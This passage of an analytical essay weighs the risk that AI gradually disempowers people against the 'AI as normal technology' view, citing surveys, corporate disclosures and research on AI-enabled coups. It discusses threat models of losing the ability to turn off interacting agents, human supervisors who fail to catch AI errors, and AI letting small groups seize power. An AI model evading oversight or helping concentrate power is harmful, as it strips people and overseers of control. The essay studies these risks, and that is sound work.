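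That is alarmingly high for a five-year period, but the survey combined harm to individuals with a loss of collective control, so the figure isn't an estimate of gradual disempowerment. Its definition covered handing key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered and losing mental abilities. The experts' comments also covered both kinds of harm. One expert was thinking of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off.

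The scale makes this harder to interpret. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the ten kinds of harm that the experts considered, including financial loss and damage to civil rights and democratic norms, but not loss of influence as such. A society that stayed rich and held elections while machines made the important decisions might score quite low. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

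Large companies rarely mention this risk in public. *Unmitigated?* examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged a risk of discrimination by AI, while four, all in the information sector (which includes software and telecommunications), acknowledged loss of human agency. None of the 100 companies sampled from the next 900 mentioned it. The study covers only public statements, so companies may be dealing with the risk privately. But annual reports mainly cover dangers to the company, so there is little reason to expect them to discuss a harm spread across society, especially one that each company adds to only slightly.

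### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative to this picture is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society at a pace set by people and organisations, and that people can remain in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

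Narayanan and Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from useful products, and products from widespread use. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners had redesigned the building and the work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a real hospital. After failures like that, hospitals have good reason to move slowly, however capable the latest model is.

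Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more capable system must be harder to control. Engineers control powerful machinery without matching its strength, through limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does, much as factory workers went from physical work to operating machines.

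On competition, they think that poorly controlled AI will usually make too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can deal with many of the exceptions. Driverless cars are an example. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise lost its permit to operate in California, and its owner later closed the robotaxi business. Waymo, which had a much better safety record, expanded.

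This is a strong reply to the idea that competition always rewards the company that delegates the most. But it works best when failures are visible. If a bank's system refuses an applicant who would have repaid, she never gets the chance to repay, so the bank never learns of the mistake, and customers and regulators can't punish the bank for it.

The prediction about jobs has a similar weakness, because a person whose job is to approve an AI's decisions isn't necessarily in control of them. The experiments on people who follow a chatbot's wrong answers suggest this. A factory worker can see when a machine is ruining the cloth, but a loan officer who supervises thousands of decisions a day would need time, information and authority to catch a bad one, and competition gives the bank a reason to cut all three.

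In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified how far their view extends in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article in the magazine Asterisk. They wrote it with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that a system that could, if it arrived and spread soon, would not be normal. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore about whether and when AI could replace people almost completely.

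### Evidence that would separate the two views

| What to look for | If people are losing influence | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income paid to workers | Falls and keeps falling | Stays fairly stable as new jobs appear |
| Companies that keep people in charge of decisions | Lose business to companies that don't | Compete well, especially where errors are costly |
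| People who supervise AI, tested with deliberate errors | Miss most of them | Catch most of them and can act on them |
| Rules requiring human control | Weaken as delegation becomes more profitable | Tighten after failures |

Ten years of rising wages would be consistent with both views, so wages are of limited use in deciding between them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model, inspired by work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before machines have taken over all the work.

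Testing supervisors is more promising because a bank or a regulator could do it now. If trained loan officers with enough time reliably caught planted errors, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that directing AI can be a real job. If they missed most of the errors, the fact that people still supervise the work would be much less reassuring, both at the bank and at Anthropic.

Current figures fit both views. Anthropic's index rose very quickly in a company that builds AI, while effects on earnings elsewhere hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the next few years for most organisations. But slow adoption doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. The most decisive evidence for that argument would be a state that no longer needs its citizens, and by then the evidence would come too late to help them much.

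### Power for the owners

Another objection is that any influence most people lose would go to the companies and governments that own the AI, not to the AI itself. In that case the problem is a very old political one, with familiar remedies such as competition law, taxes and elections.

The experts in the Delphi study were more worried about AI concentrating power and wealth than about loss of human agency. They put the chance that this would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18 per cent, or 11 per cent with precautions. None of the 200 companies in *Unmitigated?* acknowledged the risk. One expert explained that the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it, which makes their advantage difficult to reverse by technical means.

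The objection is right about who would benefit first. When both banks replace their loan officers, the banks, not the systems, keep the officers' wages. Anoush Margaryan's view that AI is only a tool fits this case well.

But a risk can be political and still be specific to AI. Landowners, industrialists and dictators have always needed large numbers of people to work for them, keep their records and fight for them. Those people could strike, leak documents or refuse to shoot. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without that kind of cooperation. Calculating software such as a spreadsheet can't replace an army, so their argument, like Kulveit and colleagues', depends on machines that can do the jobs of people who might refuse.

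Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owning AI would guarantee control for long. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners of AI companies would face the same pressure as the two banks, since an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose to one who didn't.

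The comparison supports only part of this claim, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. An owner who delegates everything can still sell the company or, with enough preparation, replace the system. She loses that power only if she can no longer tell when to use it, or if stopping the system would ruin her. The more immediate danger is that she keeps control while everyone else loses theirs.
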